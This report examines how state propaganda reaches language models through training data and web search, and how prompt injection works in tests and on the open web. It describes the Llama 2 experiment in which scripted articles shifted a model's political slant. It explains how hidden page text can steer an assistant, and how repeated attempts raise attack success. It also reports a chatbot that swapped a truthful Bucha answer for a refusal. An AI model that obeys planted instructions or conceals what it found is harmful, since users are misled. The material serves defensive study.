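State media matters most in languages with little other text. Li and colleagues found that it accounted for 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones.

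*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that state propaganda in training data changes models' output. The researchers searched CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping.

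Searches for state propaganda matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese portion of the training data. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other parts of the web.

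To find out whether commercial models had learned this material, the team used a more careful version of the completion test. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them. In the same test with 993 phrases typical of other Chinese web text, the completion rate was no higher. The state phrases were also less predictable, so the models were probably not just guessing clichés.

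In the next experiment, the team continued training Llama 2 13B, a model with little Chinese in its original training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country.

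This experiment shows that scripted news can influence a model, but not how much of it would be needed to influence a commercial one. The researchers added the articles in a concentrated batch after the main training, whereas in a developer's crawl they are scattered among billions of other pages.

Researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in both Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time. Across 37 other countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its own language where the press was less free.

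Language comparisons alone cannot show that propaganda is the cause. People who write in Chinese may be more sympathetic to China for many reasons, and censorship can remove criticism without adding propaganda. The continued-training experiment partly answers this objection because scripted articles shifted the model further than ordinary Chinese text did. Messing, a member of the team, repeated the tests on 2026 models and found that they completed state-media phrases much more often than the older models did, and that they still favoured China more when prompted in Chinese.

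Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote the scripts for newspaper readers, and models learned from the scripts because they were plentiful, free and repetitive. A state can evidently affect language models without grooming them, by dominating what people publish in its language. Now that governments can read these results, they may try to influence models on purpose.

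### Filtering and retraining

According to DFRLab, a provider can deal with propaganda in search results by blocking the site, but once a model has learned harmful content, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". This overstates the difficulty of correcting a false claim that the developer knows about. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, further training on the true capitals corrected nearly all the direct answers, though not always the decisions based on them.

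The claim is more accurate when nobody knows what the model has learned. A developer can't write corrections for a hidden backdoor, and a general sympathy for one government can't be fixed by correcting a single false sentence. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of specific training text without making the model worse. Still, their experiment changed a model's political slant with a modest amount of additional training, so it seems possible to reverse a slant the same way, though they did not try this.

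Retraining on the same data would not help either. *TildeOpen LLM* filtered its data before training. It removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and screened Russian-language text by topic. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so the developers expected Russian pages about it to be one-sided. They accept that the model may have lost some knowledge of Russian society as a result, and they have not measured whether its answers contain less propaganda.

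A list of banned websites also misses copies of propaganda on other sites. If the Chinese case is typical, most copies are on sites that no such list would include, and the Pravda network exists to republish text that first appeared somewhere else. Developers could instead search for the wording, as Waight and colleagues did. That would catch copied passages on any site but miss translations and thorough rewrites.

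## Audits of what chatbots say and which sources they cite

Searches of training data can show what text a model may have learned, but users see only its answers. Since early 2025, journalists, think tanks and academics have audited those answers by putting a fixed set of questions to several chatbots and recording the replies and the web pages they link to. The headline rates range from 5 per cent to about 70 per cent, and much of that variation arises because the teams asked different questions and counted different things.

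Most of these chatbots searched the web while answering, so the audits mainly test retrieval. A link to a propaganda site in an answer does not show that the model learned anything from that site in training.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

In July 2026 Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates websites for disinformation risk, treats the report as false. GDI researchers asked Mistral Large, a French company's model, about the village eight times and got four kinds of answer. The model either found no evidence that Russia had taken the village, reported the Russian claim with a warning that Moscow can exaggerate its gains, attributed the claim to the Russian Defence Ministry without comment, or stated the capture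 as a fact.

An answer cites a source if it names or links to the source. It repeats a claim if it includes the claim, with or without a warning, and endorses the claim if it presents the claim as true. Three of Mistral's four kinds of answer repeated the claim about Volnoye, but only one endorsed it, by stating it as fact.

A chatbot can also use a source without citing it. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. The researchers had to read its answers to work out which sources it had used, and an audit that only counted links would have missed some sources.

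### Two audits from 2025

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit did most to make chatbots' use of the Pravda network a public issue. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33 per cent of their answers. Six of the ten repeated the false story that President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

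The 33 per cent figure is the rate at which chatbots repeated a false story when asked about it. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that chatbots recycled the network's arguments "a third of the time", which readers could easily take to mean a third of everything chatbots say.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which a Harvard journal published in October 2025, reported much lower figures. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot 13 questions in English. They put each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

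Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but Copilot provided nearly all the links to the Pravda network.

The Harvard team criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, but obscurity alone can't explain the gap between the two audits. Five of the team's own 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, and another five concerned details so narrow that only Pravda stories mentioned them. The difference in how answers were counted probably matters more. The Harvard team counted an answer only if it confirmed a false claim, and it says NewsGuard also counted answers that mentioned a claim in order to flag it as disinformation. If so, NewsGuard's 33 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim without endorsing it, which the Harvard team's 5 per cent leaves out. The team also complains that NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or coding rules, so outsiders can't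 recount its answers by the stricter standard.

The lower figure also has a weakness, because it comes from only 13 questions, which the team put to the chatbots 32 times each on one day in April 2025. The repetition shows how consistent the answers were but adds little about other subjects. When the team repeated a question, Gemini's answers differed about 17 per cent of the time on whether they supported the false claim, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other three chatbots. An audit that asks each question once can therefore get a somewhat different rate by chance.

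Refusals complicate comparisons over time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes a NewsGuard audit from August 2025 in which chatbots spread false claims in 35 per cent of responses, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. If the remaining responses all corrected the false claim, the share of corrections also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Among questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 per cent, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling across all questions.

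*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, August 2026) reported another NewsGuard audit, which tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones. The gap was mainly due to refusals to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Taiwan. Refusals counted as failures in this audit because they left the user without a correction, even though they did not spread the false claim.

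The same month, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported more reassuring results. In an experiment the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states. AI summaries at the top of search results did less well but still pushed back more often than not.

### How the question changes the answer

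*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) measured the effect of wording most directly. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, wrote 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, translated them into four other languages and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. They then counted how many of the 300 answers cited Russian state media, sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies, or sites known from covert Russian campaigns.

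ISD asked chatbots a neutral question, a biased question and what it calls a malicious question on each of five topics. One neutral question, for example, was whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers. In the biased version, the user assumed that it was and asked when Ukraine would surrender. In the malicious version, the user posed as a journalist and asked for examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones.

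The overall rate, also 18 per cent, is the average of these three and would have been 11 per cent if ISD had asked only neutral questions. Any search tool would probably show some of this increase, because a person who asks for evidence on one side of an argument tends to get that side's media.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends loaded questions as realistic because some people want chatbots to confirm what they already believe and others want help producing propaganda. Both kinds of user exist, but a propagandist who has a chatbot write a false article is using it as a tool, not deceiving it. A rate that combines such requests with ordinary questions doesn't measure how often a curious person would come across propaganda.

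*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary questions. Greene and Shapiro used a program to sample documented propaganda and news items and turn them into questions. Most auditors write a few questions by hand, which lets them pick, knowingly or not, the ones most likely to produce a striking result. The study checked whether five prominent models reproduced Kremlin arguments, gave the Kremlin's view without correction, or cited known propaganda outlets. The models did so much less often than the earlier small audits suggested, and especially rarely when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

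Other audits ask for the propaganda more or less outright. *Experiment* (2025), by the Latvian investigative newsroom Re:Baltica, put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five chatbots and found Russian-funded or Kremlin-friendly sources in answers from four of the chatbots. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This is a fair test of whether AI companies apply the sanctions, but it shows little about deception, since a user who asks for RT knows where the news comes from.

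Chatbot rankings can reverse depending on what an audit measures. Gemini performed best in Re:Baltica's test and cited the fewest Russian sources in ISD's, but it supported false claims more often than any other chatbot in the Harvard audit. A ministry that chose a chatbot based on only one of these audits might choose the wrong one for its purpose.

### Broad and narrow lists of sources

For *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, put about 180 questions on the conflicts over Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in October and November 2025. Each question ended with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned media appeared in 57 per cent of the answers, one of the highest rates in these audits.

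FDD's regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They left out the BBC, which has public funding but editorial freedom, and included Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar largely funds. Al Jazeera was cited for 52 per cent of the questions, so excluding it would produce a very different headline figure. FDD describes the cited propaganda as serving the interests of America's adversaries, yet its list also includes the state news agency of Turkey, a NATO ally. FDD's figures for Russia alone are closer to ISD's. Pravda and the state agency TASS appeared in the citations for 20 per cent of neutral questions about Ukraine.

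FDD blames paywalls and blocked crawlers. It cites a survey in which 71 per cent of major news sites blocked AI systems that fetch pages for answers, while state media keep their sites open. As an example of the consequences, FDD reports that Claude cited Pravda in answer to a neutral question about casualties in Ukraine, although the first 100 Google results contained no Pravda page. But FDD also notes that Claude searches with Brave, so the difference may come from the search engines rather than the chatbot.

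FDD also warns that the linked articles were often more extreme than the answers, so a user who clicks to check a fact may end up reading propaganda. In one case ChatGPT said Israel controlled more than half of Gaza and linked to pages that gave figures of 70 and 81 per cent. One of those figures also includes areas where people were under orders to leave, so it is not directly comparable.

FDD's researchers typed their questions into the ordinary chat pages, then repeated the test through the programming interface that developers use. The second method produced far fewer state-aligned sources. Pravda appeared at about a fifth of its earlier rate, and Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 45 per cent of the questions on Gaza, down from 70 per cent. FDD could not explain the gap. Auditors who want thousands of answers usually need the programming interface, so their results may not reflect what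 most users see.

OpenAI raised a similar objection to *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos. They took 50 claims from ten articles by a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The Foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, and is under EU and US sanctions. The team asked models from five companies about the claims in English, German and French, and collected about 3,000 answers.

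Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that in 16.6 per cent of answers the model endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Even 16.6 per cent is a poor result for claims this lurid. But the figure combines endorsement with softer kinds of repetition, and the questions were ones that hardly anyone would ask without having already met the story.

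OpenAI replied that the researchers had used GPT-4.1 Mini, a model that had been available only to developers and that it had since retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the reported rate is too high. In FDD's comparison, the ordinary chat pages cited more state-aligned media.

Miller (2026) also argues, in *AI Manipulation*, that the group prepared its pages for machines, and reports that 98 per cent of the pages the team examined let AI crawlers take unlimited text. That figure means little without a comparison, because many ordinary publishers set no limit either. Euronews, for example, allows search engines to show excerpts of any length from its article on the sanctioned outlets. A more informative finding is that the group's material reached the answers through 437 different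 links, on a set of sites that made one source look like many. This fits Jones' dilemma, in which a deceiver controls several of the channels that the target uses for checking. Demos shows that the copies appeared in answers, but not whether finding more copies made a model more likely to treat a claim as true.

### Data voids and deliberate seeding

Auditors also disagree about why chatbots cite the Pravda network. Some attribute the citations to deliberate LLM grooming by the network's operators, and others to data voids, where chatbots use whatever pages they find.

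*LLMs grooming or data voids?* favours data voids over grooming as the explanation for chatbots' links to Pravda. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none appeared in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The team reasons that successful grooming would have produced links for every kind of question.

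This is good evidence that the network had not changed what these chatbots said about the war in general. It is weaker evidence about what the operators were trying to do, because anyone planting claims has good reason to choose subjects that nobody else covers. Writing for NewsGuard in *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) argues that propagandists exploit these gaps. The Harvard team accepts that someone may create a void on purpose. The two explanations are compatible, because a data void explains how a planted page gets into an answer, while grooming is a claim about why the page exists.

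GDI tested data voids by building questions from stories that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media barely covered. It collected 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 per cent of its answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of its 128 answers. Mistral did so in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated the claim, or about 34 per cent of its 128 answers.

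Claude opened more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned pages than Mistral, including TASS, RT and Sputnik, which the researchers never saw Mistral read. Yet 60 per cent of Claude's answers that repeated the claim also flagged or contradicted it, compared with 20 per cent of Mistral's. On Volnoye, Claude told the user that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it could not find independent confirmation.

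GDI picked only subjects with a void, so the 70 per cent figure applies only to such subjects and does not measure how often people ask about them. Most people will never ask about Volnoye, but a military analyst following the front line might well do so, and the only claims available about such places come from one side.

Some voids last only a few days. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video. Talarico was not an obscure subject, but a newly invented accusation has no rebuttal online until a journalist or the candidate publishes one.

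It can be hard to trace a chatbot's answer back to a planted story. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, looked for traces of fake videos in which two rock singers, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, criticised Armenia's prime minister. They asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him, and 11 of 24 answers were a confident yes. But one of those answers, from Claude, named Serj Tankian, a musician who was not in the videos. The journalists found no such criticism by Tankian, so the answer was apparently wrong, but the model may have made it up independently of the videos.

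Planting pages can also fail. John Mark Dougan runs hundreds of fake news sites and told an audience in Moscow that Russian narratives could change the world's AI. FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) records a panel at which the ISD researcher Joseph Bodnar said that, to his knowledge, none of these sites had appeared in chatbots' answers.

### The Latvian election study

The largest of these audits comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a military research body that NATO accredits but does not command. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, about 44 times as many as the Harvard team. The answers came from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Latvia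 has a large Russian-speaking minority, and the team wanted to know what these voters would see.

In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. A voter who asked in Russian was more than eight times as likely to get such a source as one who asked in Latvian. The rates varied substantially between the four assistants.

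ISD found that language made little difference, but it tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state media compete with a large independent press in all five languages. They have much less competition in Russian, partly because independent journalists face legal risks in Russia. The English rate in the Latvian study is close to the 11 per cent that ISD found for neutral questions, which suggests that the two teams may have been measuring something similar, although they asked about different subjects and used different lists.

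The covert Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile citations; most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. A person asking in Russian would have seen a Pravda link about once in 290 answers, assuming that each affected answer had one hostile citation and that the network's share was the same in every language. Pravda links would have appeared somewhat more often if some answers had several hostile citations. ISD likewise found only two Pravda links in its whole investigation. This matches the training data, which contains far more pages from openly state-run Russian outlets than from the Pravda network.

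Citations of hostile sources did not increase as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues infer from this that the differences come mainly from how the assistants select sources, and that coordinated interference played little part. The flat trend is evidence against a sudden campaign aimed at the vote, or at least a successful one. It doesn't rule out slower efforts, because a state that has published in Russian for Latvian readers for many years would produce a high and steady rate of citations. Still, the team thinks Russia's long-standing work aimed at Russian speakers abroad made the effect stronger in Latvia.

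Comparing Latvia's election with Sweden's, also in 2026, helps to separate these influences. When the researchers asked about the Swedish election in Russian, 20.9 per cent of answers cited hostile-state sources. Russian-language media play a much smaller role in Swedish politics than in Latvian politics, so this part of the effect probably comes from the language itself. The remaining gap of about 14 percentage points may reflect Latvia's media, though Russian outlets also had different things to write about in the two elections.

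The study also complicates the data-void explanation. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, whereas the Harvard team had found Pravda links only on obscure ones. The two results may concern different kinds of publisher. A network of copied articles comes up when nothing better exists, while TASS and RT are large news organisations that search engines rank well on major stories. A subject may also be well documented in Latvian and English but poorly covered by independent Russian-language sources, which would leave a data void in Russian.

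The answers were generally factual, so a high citation rate did not mean that the assistants often endorsed the sources' views. The count would include an answer that linked to a Russian state agency for the correct election date. It would also include one that cited the Russian foreign ministry for the ministry's own position, which is good practice. The more worrying finding is that the assistants rarely told users that a source was state-affiliated. A voter who followed the link for the election date could then read the agency's view of the candidates without knowing that the agency was tied to the Russian state.

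Other audits have compared how often chatbots endorse propaganda in different languages, and the companies' own policies seem to matter a good deal. European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 per cent of the same questions in English. Once, it generated a truthful answer about the massacre at Bucha but replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. Seeding would not produce that behaviour, which looks like a restriction that Yandex added.

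DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but in Russian it used the Kremlin's terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion, in 29 per cent of answers. NewsGuard found a smaller difference between languages for Chinese claims in 2026, when chatbots failed 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. Asked in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, DeepSeek cited Russia's Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

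### The rates side by side

| Audit | Questions | What the team counted | Rate | What the rate can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories put to ten chatbots | Answers that repeated the story | 33% | How chatbots respond when asked about a known falsehood |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, ten of them on narrow claims; 416 answers | Endorsing a false claim; linking to a Pravda site | 5%; 8% | How rarely four chatbots endorsed a small set of claims |
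| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions on Ukraine, from neutral to hostile; 300 answers | Citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% | How wording affects the choice of sources |
| FDD | About 180 questions on three conflicts | Citing state-aligned media of any country | 57% | How prominent such media are under a broad definition |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from one sanctioned group; about 3,000 answers | Endorsing the claims or treating them as legitimate | 16.6% | Whether models accept lurid claims from a disguised source |
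| GDI | Claims on subjects chosen as data voids; 128 answers per model | Repeating the claim | 70% and 71% | What happens once a void exists |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Election questions in three languages; 18,263 answers | Citing hostile-state sources | 34.6% Russian, 9.8% English, 4.0% Latvian | How the user's language affects the choice of sources |

In all of these studies, the researchers wrote the questions and read the answers themselves, so their rates do not measure how many people ask such questions, click on the links or change their minds. The Harvard team suggests that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots. Even those data would show only exposure. Testing whether an answer changed anyone's opinion or vote would require experiments with people.

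### Exclusion lists

To test one remedy, GDI blocked Claude from retrieving pages on a list of 191 known propaganda sites. The sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one of the 34 matching answers with it. But the list made no measurable difference to whether Claude agreed with the claim, which it did in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other.

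GDI says the numbers are too small to show a difference. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the gap between them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the test could have missed a fairly large benefit. The test does show that removing the sites does not guarantee a different answer.

One possible reason is that the same claims are available elsewhere. ISD found that ChatGPT, answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German, cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article about supposed Ukrainian war crimes. A blocklist containing only RT's own address would not have stopped this. Longer lists would catch more copies, but people would have to help compile them because models are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. When FDD asked Claude to identify the state-aligned outlets among the sources in its study, Claude missed Iran's Press TV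 and added a Cuban agency that was not among them.

Researchers have catalogued the Pravda sites, and a company could block them all with little loss to its users, but in Latvia that would have removed only 1 per cent of the hostile citations. Blocking the openly state-run outlets would remove far more, but it would also prevent a chatbot from quoting them when a user needs to know Moscow's position, and it might leave some questions in Russian with few sources.

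Companies could also take milder measures than blocking. At the FDD panel, Bodnar suggested ranking the Pravda sites lower in search results or labelling them as state-affiliated. Leah Siskind, an AI research fellow at FDD, said she would never advocate blocking them, because people should be able to read other points of view as long as they know what they are reading. ISD's written recommendations allow either blocking or labelling. A label addresses the weakness that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, because it shows the reader who is behind a source even when the answer is correct. It would help less with a claim like the capture of Volnoye, where Mistral's answer named the Russian Defence Ministry as its source but still stated that the village had fallen.

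## Prompt injection in tests and on the open web

In prompt injection, a model treats planted text as an instruction, whereas a false report that a village has fallen affects a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot treats it as information. AI companies publish results from prompt injection tests, and several security teams have searched the web and email traffic for real attacks.

### How a model comes to follow a stranger's text

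Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three kettles and recommend one. The assistant opens a web page for each. One manufacturer has added an instruction to its page, invisible in a browser, for any AI reading it to recommend this kettle over the others. The assistant's software extracts the text of all three pages and adds it to the model's input, after the company's standing instructions and the user's question. The model may ignore the hidden instruction, or even warn the user about it. But it may also treat the instruction as part of its task and recommend the kettle without telling the user why.

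Developers mark where the user's message ends and a web page begins, and they train models to give the user's words priority. But the model learns this priority only as a tendency, which a planted sentence can sometimes override. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) slightly overstates the problem when it traces this weakness to the input itself, which it describes as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" in which nothing marks some words as orders and others as material to read.

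Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. Coding agents, for example, look for a file called AGENTS.md, in which a project's owners explain how to work on their code. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes agents that followed a malicious file of this kind. Coding agents normally follow such files, so safety depends on who wrote them.

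The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. Early attackers mostly typed their instructions directly into a chatbot. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and showed that text hidden in a web page could redirect Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. Soon afterwards the computer scientist Mark Riedl got Bing to call him a time travel expert by asking it to in an invisible note on his home page.

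### Test results

To test a model, researchers give it an ordinary task, plant an instruction in the material it has to read, and check whether it follows the instruction. The security firm Gray Swan runs one such benchmark, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for a model from late 2025. Anthropic also publishes results in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, and VentureBeat and Digital Applied (2026) report figures from two of them. OpenAI attacks its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the results from August 2026.

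| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, "very strong" attacks | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% without added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% without added safeguards | VentureBeat |
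| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% without added safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over all attacks | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |

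The number of attempts matters a great deal, because an attacker can send a hundred emails with little more effort than one. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts 38 per cent of the time, and at least once in a hundred attempts 99 per cent of the time. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent, probably because some attacks fail however often the attacker tries them, while others succeed quickly. The average success rate for single attempts is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a user whom an attacker targets repeatedly.

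Attack success also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 never followed the planted instruction in the restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through its screen, attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced their success rate in that setting by about a quarter. The attacks may have differed between the two system cards, so the later coding results for Opus 4.8 do not show that the newer model was weaker.

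OpenAI's tests suggest that models find it harder to resist instructions planted in the material they read than direct attempts by the user to override the company's rules. The largest version of GPT-5.6, called Sol, failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. A model has to read a web page closely to do its job, which may make it harder to train the model to disregard parts of the page. TechRepublic points out that these percentages measure results in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

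Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

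Researchers outside the companies still get past the defenses. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. An agent with a low average failure rate can still be broken, because a skilled team needs only one method that works. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

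### Injections on the open web

The most detailed field study is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's archive for October 2025, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about the attack. After reviewing the matches, the team counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

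Site operators placed 81 per cent of the injections, often in headers that a web server sends with a page but visitors never see. Another 18 per cent were in material that other people had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 2 per cent were in comments and other user posts.

The team then added results from two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Many site owners were using injections to defend their sites against scrapers. Some injections had more than one purpose. The largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word.

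Only 1,521 injections tried to improve someone's reputation, including 48 that promoted a job candidate, and only 13 tried to extract confidential information. The closest equivalent to propaganda was an instruction on 540 pages of a single host, which described each page as the authoritative source on its subject and told the model not to trust any other. Such an instruction could serve a company selling something as well as a propagandist.

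These injections seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of them, gave the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary each time, for 5,200 runs in total. When the page was reduced to plain text, the models followed the planted instruction 3.9 per cent of the time (8 per cent for small models). When the models received the page's HTML code, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden from human readers. The rate was only 0.2 per cent for the server's complete response, but that format was often too long for the models, and about a quarter of those runs ended in an error.

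In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools in this experiment, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. The rates do not show how often an agent with access to a mailbox would obey, and nobody knows how many real assistants have followed instructions on these pages.

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl, using its Gemini model to sort the matches and people to check the results. Its researchers mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, and instructions to add context to AI summaries. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page of endless text. A few injections were designed to steal data or delete the user's files, but the researchers thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and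 February 2026. Google did not say how many there were, so the increase could be from a very small base.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The search found them on just eight pages in a million, but it covered only phrases that researchers already knew.

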